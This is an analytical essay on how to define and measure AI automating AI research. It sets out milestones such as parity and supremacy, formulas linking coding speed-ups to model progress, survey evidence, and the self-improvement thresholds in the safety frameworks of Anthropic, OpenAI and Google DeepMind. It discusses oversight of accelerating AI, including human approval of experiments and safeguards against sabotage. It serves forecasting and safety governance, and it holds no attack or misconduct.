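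Cotra's earlier test for full automation of AI research falls between parity and supremacy. The test is met if firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%, a figure Cotra calls "pretty arbitrary".

The example below follows an imaginary lab with a fixed stock of chips. Without AI, its staff would produce 100 units of research progress per month.

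| Stage | People only | AI only | Both | Loss without people | Loss without AI | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 150 | 100% | 33% | None |
| 2 | 100 | 5 | 250 | 98% | 60% | Adequacy |
| 3 | 100 | 120 | 400 | 70% | 75% | Parity |
| 4 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% | 90% | Cotra's full automation |
| 5 | 100 | 2,100 | 2,000 | 5% gain | 95% | Supremacy |

At stage 2, AI makes the lab two and a half times as productive but can do almost nothing alone. At stage 3, losing its staff would hurt the lab less than losing its AI, but it would still cut output by 70%, so parity is far from replacement. By stage 5, people slow the lab down because the AI has to wait for them and explain things to them.

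The automated coder is Cotra's parity applied to coding alone, apart from the limit on computing power. The AI Futures Project's summer update suggests that this milestone might be far from full automation. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that when AI alone can match a company's coders, the coders will be working about 20 times as fast with AI as without it. If so, a company with an automated coder would still need its programmers, because removing either them or the AI would cut coding output by 95%, from 20 units to one.

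Adequacy is the hardest of the three to observe. Cotra points out that nobody would hand research over to AI as soon as it could barely cope. In April 2026 Cotra thought AI agents left in charge of AI research would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, but wouldn't have been "totally shocked" to learn that the agents were already adequate. Tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might still advance the field a little over several years. The length of the trial therefore matters, because a lab's unfinished training runs could produce some progress for a month after the human staff left, and agents that had stalled for a month might recover later.

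Removing the AI raises a similar problem. One Anthropic employee said in the first half of 2026 that they had last written code about five months earlier. If Claude disappeared overnight, someone like this would be slower than before Claude existed, at least until they got back into practice. A lab could reach parity partly because its people had got worse at working alone. Cotra's test should specify whether the people get time to readjust.

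### Hard cases

A lab could have AI write nearly all its code while people choose the experiments. Anthropic was close to this in May 2026, when Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. Such a lab can reach both coding milestones, since neither requires AI to choose anything. But a high share of the code isn't enough to reach them, because it is weak evidence of what AI could do alone. Engineers at Anthropic still directed and reviewed Claude's work, and if they left and nobody could handle the remaining tasks, work on the whole codebase might stop.

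The same lab doesn't meet any definition that covers all research, unless its AI could choose experiments well if people let it. Anthropic has tested something close to this. Its staff found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn in a session with Claude, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model of April 2026 made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The models were improving, but researchers who were on the right track still had much better judgment. Poor judgment might still be enough for adequacy, though, since AI would only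 have to choose a useful experiment now and then.

In the next case, AI could do everything that the staff does, but at fifty times the price. Suppose a lab pays its researchers and engineers $1 billion a year and spends $10 billion on computing. Matching the staff's work with AI would cost $50 billion. This AI meets Clark's definition and the first wording of ASARA, since neither includes a limit on cost. The lab could not reach parity, because its entire computing budget would buy only a fifth of the staff's work and leave no chips for experiments. It could still reach adequacy by running a few AI researchers slowly.

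The automated coder test is just as hard to pass. If coders account for $400 million of the payroll, replacing them with AI would cost $20 billion. The test allows 5% of the computing budget, or $500 million, which would cover 2.5% of their work. In this case, a forecaster who asks whether AI can replace researchers would answer yes, while one who asks whether any company would want to replace them would answer no. The lab would keep hiring for now, but the two forecasters might soon agree if the price of running AI keeps falling.

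In a third lab, AI systems propose, run and interpret the experiments, and people's only job is to approve the large ones. Whether the lab still needs them depends on how many wasted experiments their review prevents. Suppose the lab completes eight large experiments a month with approvals, all of them useful, and could complete ten without. If three of the ten would be wasted without review, removing the people cuts useful output from eight to seven, or by 12.5%. The lab then passes Cotra's test for full automation but hasn't reached supremacy. If only one would be wasted, removing the people raises useful output to nine, so the lab has reached supremacy even though it still employs them.

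These tests count only research output. A reviewer who stops a dangerous training run lowers output, so by Cotra's measure the lab would be better off without that reviewer. Supremacy is therefore a poor guide to whether people should leave. Favaro and Clark expect people to move into overseeing and verifying the work of an AI-run "virtual lab", even after full recursive self-improvement. If so, research that needs human approval can still be autonomous in their sense, though a strict reader of "no-human-involved" would object. The AI Futures Project avoids the problem by forecasting what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, so a law requiring human approval might keep people in the lab for decades without delaying any of the project's milestones.

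Finally, AI might match the median researcher at choosing experiments but fall short of the best. This matters a great deal if chips are scarce, because each badly chosen experiment displaces a better one. Lifland's median estimate, in the same update, is that an experiment chosen by a top researcher is worth four times as much as one chosen by a median researcher. If each median choice counts as one unit of progress, a lab with enough chips for 100 experiments a month would produce 400 units with its best researchers choosing and AI doing the coding. With AI alone it would produce 100, or 75% less, so it would be far from full automation by Cotra's test. Extra copies of the AI wouldn't help, because they would have no chips for more experiments.

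The lab may nevertheless have reached parity. If its people could code and run only 20 experiments a month without AI, they would produce 80 units, less than the AI does alone. If they could code and run 30, they would produce 120, and the lab would not be at parity. The two cases differ only in the speed of human coding, not in the AI's judgment.

This AI could satisfy Clark's definition if most progress is as unglamorous as Clark believes. It could also count as an automated coder, which only has to match the output of an ordinary coding staff. It is not a superhuman AI researcher under either version, and it fails the second wording of ASARA because it would be a weaker replacement for the company's best people. The AI Futures Project's summer update mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. To apply that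 result to any of these definitions, a forecaster would need to know whether the experts were closer to the median researcher at a leading company or to the best.

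## From faster coding to faster AI progress

AI can speed up a lab's research long before it can do that research alone, so many definitions of AI self-improvement concern speed. Converting one measure of speed into another requires a few formulas and several assumptions.

### One lab, six numbers

Suppose a lab's researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments, interpreting results and going to meetings. AI then lets them code eight times as fast but doesn't help with the rest. They still spend half their time coding, so they write eight times as much code.

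If they did only the work they used to do, the coding would take an eighth as long and the rest would take as long as ever. The total time would fall from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 0.56, which is a speed gain of 1.8. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone,

speed gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Even instantaneous coding would only double this lab's speed, because the other half of the work would remain.

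But the researchers have changed what they do. Each month now includes half a month of coding, which would take four months without AI, and half a month of other work. The whole month's work would take 4.5 months without AI. Ryan Greenblatt calls this ratio of 4.5 to 1 "current work acceleration" in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The ratio exaggerates the benefit, because people give AI tasks that they would never have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If Claude took the whole month, it worked 48 times as fast as a person. But the company would not otherwise have done the work, so it presumably valued the fixes at less than four years of an engineer's time.

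Labour uplift lies between these two speed gains. Calculating it requires knowing how much extra code adds to research output when the other work doesn't keep up. A common assumption is that research output equals code multiplied by other work, each raised to the power of its share of researchers' time before AI. For this lab both powers are a half, so eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Researchers without AI would have to do everything 2.8 times as fast to match that. Hiring 2.8 times as many people would help less, because a larger team needs more coordination. Cotra compares labour uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through several days for each day that passes outside.

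The last two numbers describe the lab's results. Faster researchers still share the same chips, so algorithms improve only about 1.7 times as fast. Part of the models' progress comes from larger training runs, which AI hasn't sped up, so the models improve about 1.5 times as fast.

| Measure | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Code output | Code written now and before AI | 8 |
| Time saved on present tasks | This month's work without and with AI | 4.5 |
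| Labour uplift | Speed that researchers without AI would need | 2.8 |
| Time saved on former tasks | The old work without and with AI | 1.8 |
| Progress multiplier | Algorithmic progress with and without AI | 1.7 |
| Pace of capability progress | Improvement of models now and before AI | 1.5 |

Workers who report a "productivity gain" could mean any of the first four. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and asked separately about the speed of their tasks and the value of their work. The median reported speed gain was 3, while the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2. In a lab like the imaginary one, a speed gain of 3 on present tasks would mean a labour uplift of 2.2, so the workers reported a bigger gap between speed and value than this simple model predicts.

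Anthropic also gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. The 52-fold speedup applies to one small program. It does not measure research speed, and Anthropic warns against interpreting it as a real-world gain in training.

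### From faster researchers to better models

To improve its algorithms, a lab needs people to devise and code experiments, and chips to run them. Economists often use a Cobb-Douglas function for such pairs of inputs. If *L* is labour, *C* is computing power for experiments and *w* is the weight of labour, research effort *R* is

R = Lʷ × C¹⁻ʷ

Doubling both inputs doubles the research effort. If AI provides a labour uplift of *U* and the lab has the same chips it would have had anyway, the progress multiplier is Uʷ. With equal weights, this is the square root of *U*, so the lab must speed up its researchers fourfold to double its algorithmic progress.

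The next step brings in training computation. Suppose that in a normal year a company's algorithms become four times as efficient and its training computation doubles. Its effective compute then grows eightfold, or by three doublings, and algorithms provide two of the three. With a progress multiplier of 2.5, algorithms would provide five doublings a year and chips still one. That makes six, so the overall pace has doubled. If algorithms normally provide a share *a* of the progress, and the progress multiplier is *m*,

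pace = a × m + (1 − a)

Redwood Research sets *w* to 0.55 and *a* to two-thirds in these formulas. A labour uplift of 4 then makes algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast and models about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take a labour uplift of about 5.3, or about 8 in the AI Futures Project's model, as Redwood Research understands it.

Anthropic used a very different conversion in April 2026. In the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, the company reported a productivity uplift of about 4 and estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require an uplift roughly ten times as large. By Redwood Research's formula, a labour uplift of 40 would make progress 5.4 times as fast. Anthropic may have meant something other than labour uplift, or it may have an unpublished model in which labour matters much less. In either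 case, outsiders couldn't tell from the figure of 4 how close the company was to a doubling.

Mixing up the measures can also make a large acceleration sound small. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and warned that this was a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive. With equal weights for labour and chips, a labour uplift of 1.7 would make progress only 1.2 times as fast. AI would have to provide a labour uplift of about 4 to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

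### Working backwards from a doubled pace

Cotra made the same kind of calculation in reverse, starting from METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If only algorithms have sped up, they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The formula above gives 2.5 if algorithms normally provide two-thirds of progress and 3 if they provide half. Cotra then widened the range to between 2 and 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it were uncertain. If labour and chips are equally important, the labour uplift is the square of these numbers, or 4 to 9.

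That would be enough to start the acceleration but not to maintain it. A lab that improves its algorithms faster also uses up the easy ideas faster. In the growth equation g = R / Aᵈ, software that is twice as good needs 2ᵈ times the research effort for the same growth. Suppose a lab's algorithms normally become four times as efficient each year, and the lab doubles that rate, so the same gain takes six months. This initially takes a labour uplift of 4. After six months, the lab's software is twice as good as it would otherwise have been. If *d* is 1, maintaining the faster rate now takes twice the research effort, which raises the required labour uplift to 16. If *d* is 0.5, the required uplift is 8. Anthropic had already been accelerating for several months, so Cotra raised the estimate to about 10 but called it very uncertain.

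The table shows how much the answer depends on each assumption. In the base case, AI has just doubled the overall pace, algorithms normally provide two-thirds of progress, labour and chips have equal weight, and the company's computing power has grown as usual. Each other row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Base case | 6.3 |
| Algorithms normally provide half of progress | 9 |
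| AI has raised the pace to 1.7, not 2 | 4.2 |
| Training computation is also growing twice as fast as usual | 4 |
| The lab has twice its expected chips for experiments | 3.1 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.3 | 21 |
| The faster pace has lasted six months, with d = 0.5 | 18 |
| The faster pace has lasted six months, with d = 1 | 50 |

Redwood Research considers both alternative weights somewhat plausible. The two rows on lasting acceleration suggest that Cotra's increase from "4 to 9" to 10 was modest. If algorithms had been improving 2.5 times as fast for half a year, even a moderate value of *d* would raise the requirement well above 10.

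The row on chips for experiments points the other way. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments. If Anthropic increased these chips in proportion to its labour uplift, AI would account for less than half of the acceleration. This argument from incentives doesn't establish how many chips Anthropic gave its researchers, but it identifies a weakness in Cotra's calculation, which attributes any gain from extra experiments to labour.

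All of these cases assume that people can partly make up for scarce chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas function, and 0 if extra labour is useless without extra chips. With equal weights, the general formula is

R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits what labour can achieve, however fast the researchers become.

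| Elasticity σ | Highest possible progress multiplier | Labour uplift for a multiplier of 2 | Labour uplift for 2.5 | Labour uplift for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 4.6 | 8.2 | 14 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 5.8 | 14 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | Unreachable | Unreachable | Unreachable |

Poor substitution therefore makes Cotra's conclusion more dramatic. If AI alone doubled the pace and chips are a severe constraint, the labour uplift must be 14 or more. With σ at 0.5, AI could never raise the overall pace above about 1.7 times its original level. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) therefore infers that the twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, though chips could still become a constraint later.

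The same limit applies to forecasts about full automation. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that AI able to do all of a lab's research would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. With equal weights and a fixed stock of chips, a multiplier of 8 is possible only if σ is above 0.75. Most of the researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* would probably find that optimistic, since they named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint.

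### What eight times as much code implies

Predicting AI progress from an increase in code requires an estimate of how much the extra code raises productivity. Anthropic described its eightfold increase in code per engineer, measured in the second quarter of 2026, as "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the real gain, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If code output increases by a factor of *M* and *p* is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, the labour uplift is Mᵖ. This gives 2.8, the same as in the imaginary lab.

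Kwa found that this result hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other research work. If it substitutes poorly, with σ at 0.5, researchers who can code faster gain little from more code, so they move most of their time to other work. To write eight times as much code in the 17% of their time left for coding, they must code 23 times as fast. The time they have freed brings their uplift to 2.75. If code substitutes easily, with σ at 3, they spend 95% of their time coding, need to be only 4.2 times as fast, and have an uplift of 3.07.

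The estimates are this close partly by luck. If *s* is the speed-up in coding per hour, Kwa's model implies

M = s^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the uplift is proportional to (ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*, which is zero when *M* is about 7.4. Anthropic's engineers were writing 8 times as much code, which is close to that value, so the result depends little on σ there. It would have depended much more on σ if they had been writing 2 or 50 times as much.

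Kwa also considered that AI might speed up unimportant code much more than important code. Accounting for this lowered the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone was about 2.5.

These calculations assume that a typical line of code is as useful as it used to be, but there are good reasons to doubt that. AI may use more lines for the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, the ten developers who worked both with and without AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, which Kwa calls a "sketchy" central estimate, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. People also write code that they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for viewing the dependencies between a project's tasks.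 Some engineers may also be writing more code because it has become fun.

Kwa doubts that verbose code explains most of the increase. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of it. It rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level over the next two quarters, and Kwa had heard that the newer models were not much more verbose. AI probably also helps with work other than coding. If it makes that work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

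Nate Rush, who commented on Kwa's draft, found an uplift of 2 plausible but thought Kwa concluded too much from a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's engineers are writing only about 2.5 times as much real code, and the square root of that is 1.6. Rush was also more worried about who counts as a contributor. Anthropic's text refers to "the typical engineer", but Kwa interprets the figure as an average, which a few people running many agents could raise a great deal.

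If labour and chips are equally important, Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 implies that AI was making Anthropic's models improve about 1.4 times as fast in the spring of 2026, and Rush's numbers imply about 1.2. Kwa expected AI research to go twice as fast once the labour uplift reached about 3.5. That is correct for algorithms if labour has a weight of 0.55, but it omits the step from algorithms to models. At an uplift of 3.5, overall progress would be only about 1.7 times as fast, so a company that measures overall progress would need a higher uplift to record a doubling.

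### How much of the gain reaches the finished product

Studies of ordinary software suggest that even Rush's estimate could be too high. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

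Much less of this reached users. According to Quartz (2026), conversational assistants led developers to write 741% more lines of code, or 8.4 times as many, which is close to Anthropic's figure. But developers submitted only 65% more code for review and finished 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large marketplaces, but no increase in total use. They attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks and estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25.

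This is hard to reconcile with Kwa's argument that an elasticity below 0.5 is implausible at Anthropic. At 0.25, engineers who used their time well would write eight times as much code only if AI made them code about 270 times as fast, and they would then spend under 2% of their time coding. Kwa takes this as evidence that the elasticity must be higher. But it could equally be evidence that engineers write far more code than is useful, in which case Kwa's method would overestimate the uplift. Kwa's elasticity also measures how well coding substitutes for other work, whereas the other measures how well AI substitutes for people. And research code doesn't have to reach customers, so a quick script that shows whether an idea works may be valuable even if nobody runs it again.

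*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison, using 802 developers at a single software firm. The firm's technology chief had ordered that merged pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per engineer double within a year. The firm did not limit the use of AI tools, and it nearly reached the target in the tenth month, when AI was writing about 90% of its pull requests. He and colleagues compared developers with themselves before they used AI and found an increase of about 12% at first, which grew with use to 50%.

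The new pull requests were larger than the old ones, so the developers hadn't simply cut their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes they later reversed didn't go up either. But each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved them without comment. He and his colleagues think most firms would gain less than this one, since it was unusually keen on AI. Anthropic's staff have access to stronger models, so they could well gain more. Even so, a lab where AI writes nearly all the code may be only one and a half to two times as productive.

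Experiments could in principle settle the matter, but they have become hard to run. In an early 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The results varied so much that *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a later reanalysis, put the probability of an overall slowdown at between 66% and 79%. The tools are long out of date, but how badly people judged their own speed remains relevant.

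METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, although neither result excluded a small slowdown. The true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that the data were unreliable and began redesigning the study.

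The remaining evidence on the leading labs is mostly self-reports. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic researchers put their median gain at 2 with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In March, the median answer among 130 employees was about 4 with Mythos Preview, and by November staff were informally reporting about 12. METR criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

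The March poll asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. If respondents had the same mix of tasks in mind, Amdahl's law means AI must have sped up more than three-quarters of their work to make them four times as fast. Anthropic itself expected the true speedup to be somewhat less than 4x, while Redwood Research guessed 1.55x.

Cotra notes that 12 is surprisingly close to the labour uplift of 10 that a doubled pace seems to require. But the staff may have been exaggerating. If they overestimated as much in November as Redwood Research thought they had in the spring, the true labour uplift was between 4 and 5. If labour and chips are equally important, that would be enough to start an acceleration to about 1.8 times the old pace, but probably not to maintain it for long as ideas got harder to find.

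METR recommends that companies define the question more carefully, ask about value instead of speed, and survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. The answers would still be opinions, but they would be about labour uplift, the number the formulas require.

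## Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework with thresholds for AI that does AI research. Some thresholds concern whether AI can replace researchers and others concern how fast research moves, and each company measures both differently. A lab could cross Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's highest one.

### How Anthropic's definition changed

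In October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a single threshold for AI research. According to ETO AGORA's archived copy, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model would reach it by either fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The second would be a much bigger change, since a company could automate the work of its entry-level researchers without making much faster progress. Anthropic split the two into separate thresholds in March 2025, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists them as AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5.

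The AI R&D-4 threshold kept the entry-level researcher as its benchmark. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have to protect the model's weights against theft by non-state attackers, a standard it calls ASL-3 security. The company would also have to identify in writing the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced those risks to an acceptable level.

Anthropic would consider its AI R&D-5 threshold reached if it observed or projected that the effective compute of the world's most capable model would grow as much in one year as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. It put the average at 35-fold a year by multiplying estimates for growth in training computation (4.2-fold), gains in algorithmic efficiency (2.8-fold) and improvements made after training (roughly 3-fold). Two such years make 35², or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.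 If training computation had kept growing 4.2-fold a year, the other two factors together would have had to provide about 290-fold growth, instead of 8.4-fold, to reach 1,225-fold in one year.

The threshold was meant for AI that accelerates research, but the calculation did not check the cause of the 1,000-fold increase. A rival's purchase of a vast number of chips would have counted towards it just as better algorithms would. At AI R&D-5, Anthropic would have needed at least ASL-4 security, which should prevent theft by states.

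Anthropic also had a simpler test for ruling out both levels. It could assume a model was below them if the model could not perform a wide range of software tasks that take a skilled person two to eight hours. This test worked only while models were weak. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but admitted in its log of policy updates that ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

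Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no threshold for AI that can replace an entry-level researcher. It covers the misalignment risks that AI R&D-4 had addressed in a separate category, for AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage. The remaining threshold for AI research is for a model able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one year.

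Readers noticed that this had two meanings. AI might double the rate at which models improve, or it might double the productivity of researchers, which is much easier. By the formulas in the previous section, a labour uplift of 2 makes models improve only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) chose the first meaning. It also added a second way to meet the threshold, the replacement of the entire research staff. Finally, it replaced the 2018 to 2024 baseline with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI.

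In its update log, Anthropic described these changes as a clarification that did not significantly alter the substance. In the policy's own changelog, it acknowledged "some substantive changes", which is more accurate. Given an agreed measure, researchers can look up how fast AI improved between 2018 and 2024, but they cannot observe how fast it would be improving now without AI's help.

### The July 2026 version, clause by clause

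Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. The company considers the threshold met if it determines that its models pass either of two tests.

One test requires Anthropic's models to be able to substitute fully for all of its research scientists and research engineers "at competitive costs", which the company defines as within a factor of 5. Only ability matters, so the company could pass without dismissing anyone. The imaginary lab with a research payroll of $1 billion and a computing budget of $10 billion would pass if AI could do the staff's work for $5 billion, although replacing the staff at that price would make no financial sense.

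The other test, for "dramatic acceleration", is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI's aggregate capabilities at double the baseline rate. A footnote defines this as two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, training computation normally triples each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold a year, or 81-fold in two years. To achieve 81-fold growth in one year while computation still only triples, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. The footnote also distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity.

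An 81-fold year looks far easier to reach than the 1,000-fold year of the 2025 policy. Against the older 35-fold baseline, it would be only about 1.2 times the average pace. Most of the gap comes from improvements made after training, which the older estimate counted as a separate factor of 3 and the new example leaves out. Without that factor, the old baseline would be about 12-fold a year, and doubling its pace would mean about 140-fold. The 9-fold figure is only an illustration, but the policy gives no actual figure. Two observers could therefore disagree about whether an 81-fold year was double the usual pace or only slightly above it.

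The baseline has had two parts since July. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and twice the fastest pace it has observed over at least three generations of models without them. The company added the second comparison because AI might only offset other factors that were slowing progress. The pace could then be double what it would have been without AI, yet no faster than before. Anthropic doesn't want to count that case, since the same balance might continue.

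The table applies the April and July baselines to three labs. All growth is in effective compute per year.

| Lab | Growth expected without AI | Fastest past growth | Actual growth | Doubled under April wording? | Doubled under July wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offsets a slowdown | 3-fold | 9-fold | 9-fold | Yes | No |
| AI speeds up a steady lab | 9-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold | Yes | Yes |
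| The lab also buys many more chips | 27-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold | No | No |

The third lab has doubled its best past pace, but its new chips alone would have produced 27-fold growth. It would need 729-fold growth to meet the threshold.

It must also be "plausible" that the doubling is substantially attributable to the automation of research or engineering, and not to extra staff, chips or general productivity. This condition matters if Anthropic misjudges what its pace would be without AI, since a correct estimate would already separate out AI's contribution. For example, if human researchers unexpectedly found a much better training method, progress might exceed the forecast with little help from AI, and the condition would stop Anthropic from counting it.

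"Plausible" is a low standard of proof, but the next condition is stricter. In the July version, AI must contribute to the doubling in such a way that continuing the trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration". The April version required only that it "could". The change matters for a lab whose pace doubles once and then stays level. In the first months, such a lab might well accelerate further, so it could meet the April condition, but it would meet the July condition only if further acceleration looked likely. Anthropic says it wants to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". The July wording fits that purpose better, but it requires judging the strength of the feedback, which is much harder to measure than a doubled pace.

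Two parts of the threshold are still unclear. "Observe or expect" doesn't specify a date or probability, so a company that thinks its pace will double in 2028 might or might not have met the threshold already. "AI progress" could mean progress at Anthropic or across the industry. The 2025 policy referred to the world's most capable model, whoever made it.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when it has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with the same researchers in 2024.

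Most people can picture such an assistant, but it's hard to say how much faster a lab would progress if everyone had one. If each assistant added as much useful work as the researcher does, the labour uplift would be 2. With equal weights for labour and chips, and algorithms providing half of progress, models would then improve about 1.2 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, since engineers mostly help with code. OpenAI treats this level as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and as a deadline for making progress on the safety and security work it will need at the next level. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold "not too high", because models below it aren't frightening in this respect.

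A company can't tell whether it has reached a threshold from how much work its agents do. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents were doing three days' work for every day that its human researchers worked (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). Those three days' work may be worth less than one assistant's day if much of the work has little value.

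A model reaches the Critical level if it can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with "fully automated AI R&D". Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which the framework does not define further. The lagging indicator is a model that causes a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. The model must sustain this pace for several months.

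OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. That is close to the 19 weeks between the full release of o1 in December 2024 and the release of o3 in April 2025. But only 14 weeks passed between OpenAI's preview of o1 in September and its announcement of o3 in December, and a fifth of that is less than three weeks. The framework doesn't specify which events to count from, or how to recognize an equivalent step between later models.

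Five times the usual pace is a much more demanding standard than Anthropic's doubling. If algorithms normally provide half of progress and training computation keeps growing as usual, algorithms must improve nine times as fast to meet it. With equal weights, this requires a labour uplift of 81, compared with 9 for a doubling. If chips limit what extra labour can achieve, there may be no labour uplift large enough.

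The lagging indicator is also met very late. If "several months" means four, the lab will have made 20 months of progress at the 2024 pace by then. The leading indicator could give an earlier warning, but only if people agree on what a superhuman research scientist is.

The definition can also miss AI research that is fully automated in the ordinary sense. If AI could do all of a lab's research as well as its present staff, but no better, and a shortage of chips kept progress slow, that would satisfy neither indicator.

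OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards during the development of any Critical model. It also requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Taken alone, the second requirement could mean that OpenAI may resume development once it has specified these measures, even if they are not yet in place.

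OpenAI has already had to apply its Critical level in cybersecurity. In August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra, and it paused work. It delayed its largest training run and required new monitoring that adds about 20% to computing costs. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also announced a rewrite of the framework, most of which dates from 2023. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and described the stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI might also respond to Critical self-improvement with a temporary pause and more safeguards, but safeguards against hackers wouldn't be enough for a model that was accelerating its own development.

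Reaching this level would also come close to meeting one of OpenAI's own goals. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, lists three goals, the first of which includes building an automated AI researcher while finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop. OpenAI could meet that goal without reaching Critical, since an automated researcher needn't be superhuman, but it is deliberately working towards a level at which its own rules would require it to stop.

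### Google DeepMind's two levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework separates acceleration from automation. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. The February 2025 version also covered models that could have this effect but had not yet had it, and it gave twice the pace of 2020 to 2024 as an example of substantial acceleration. The September version gives no number or dates, so a company whose AI progress had sped up by half could argue either way about whether it had reached the level.

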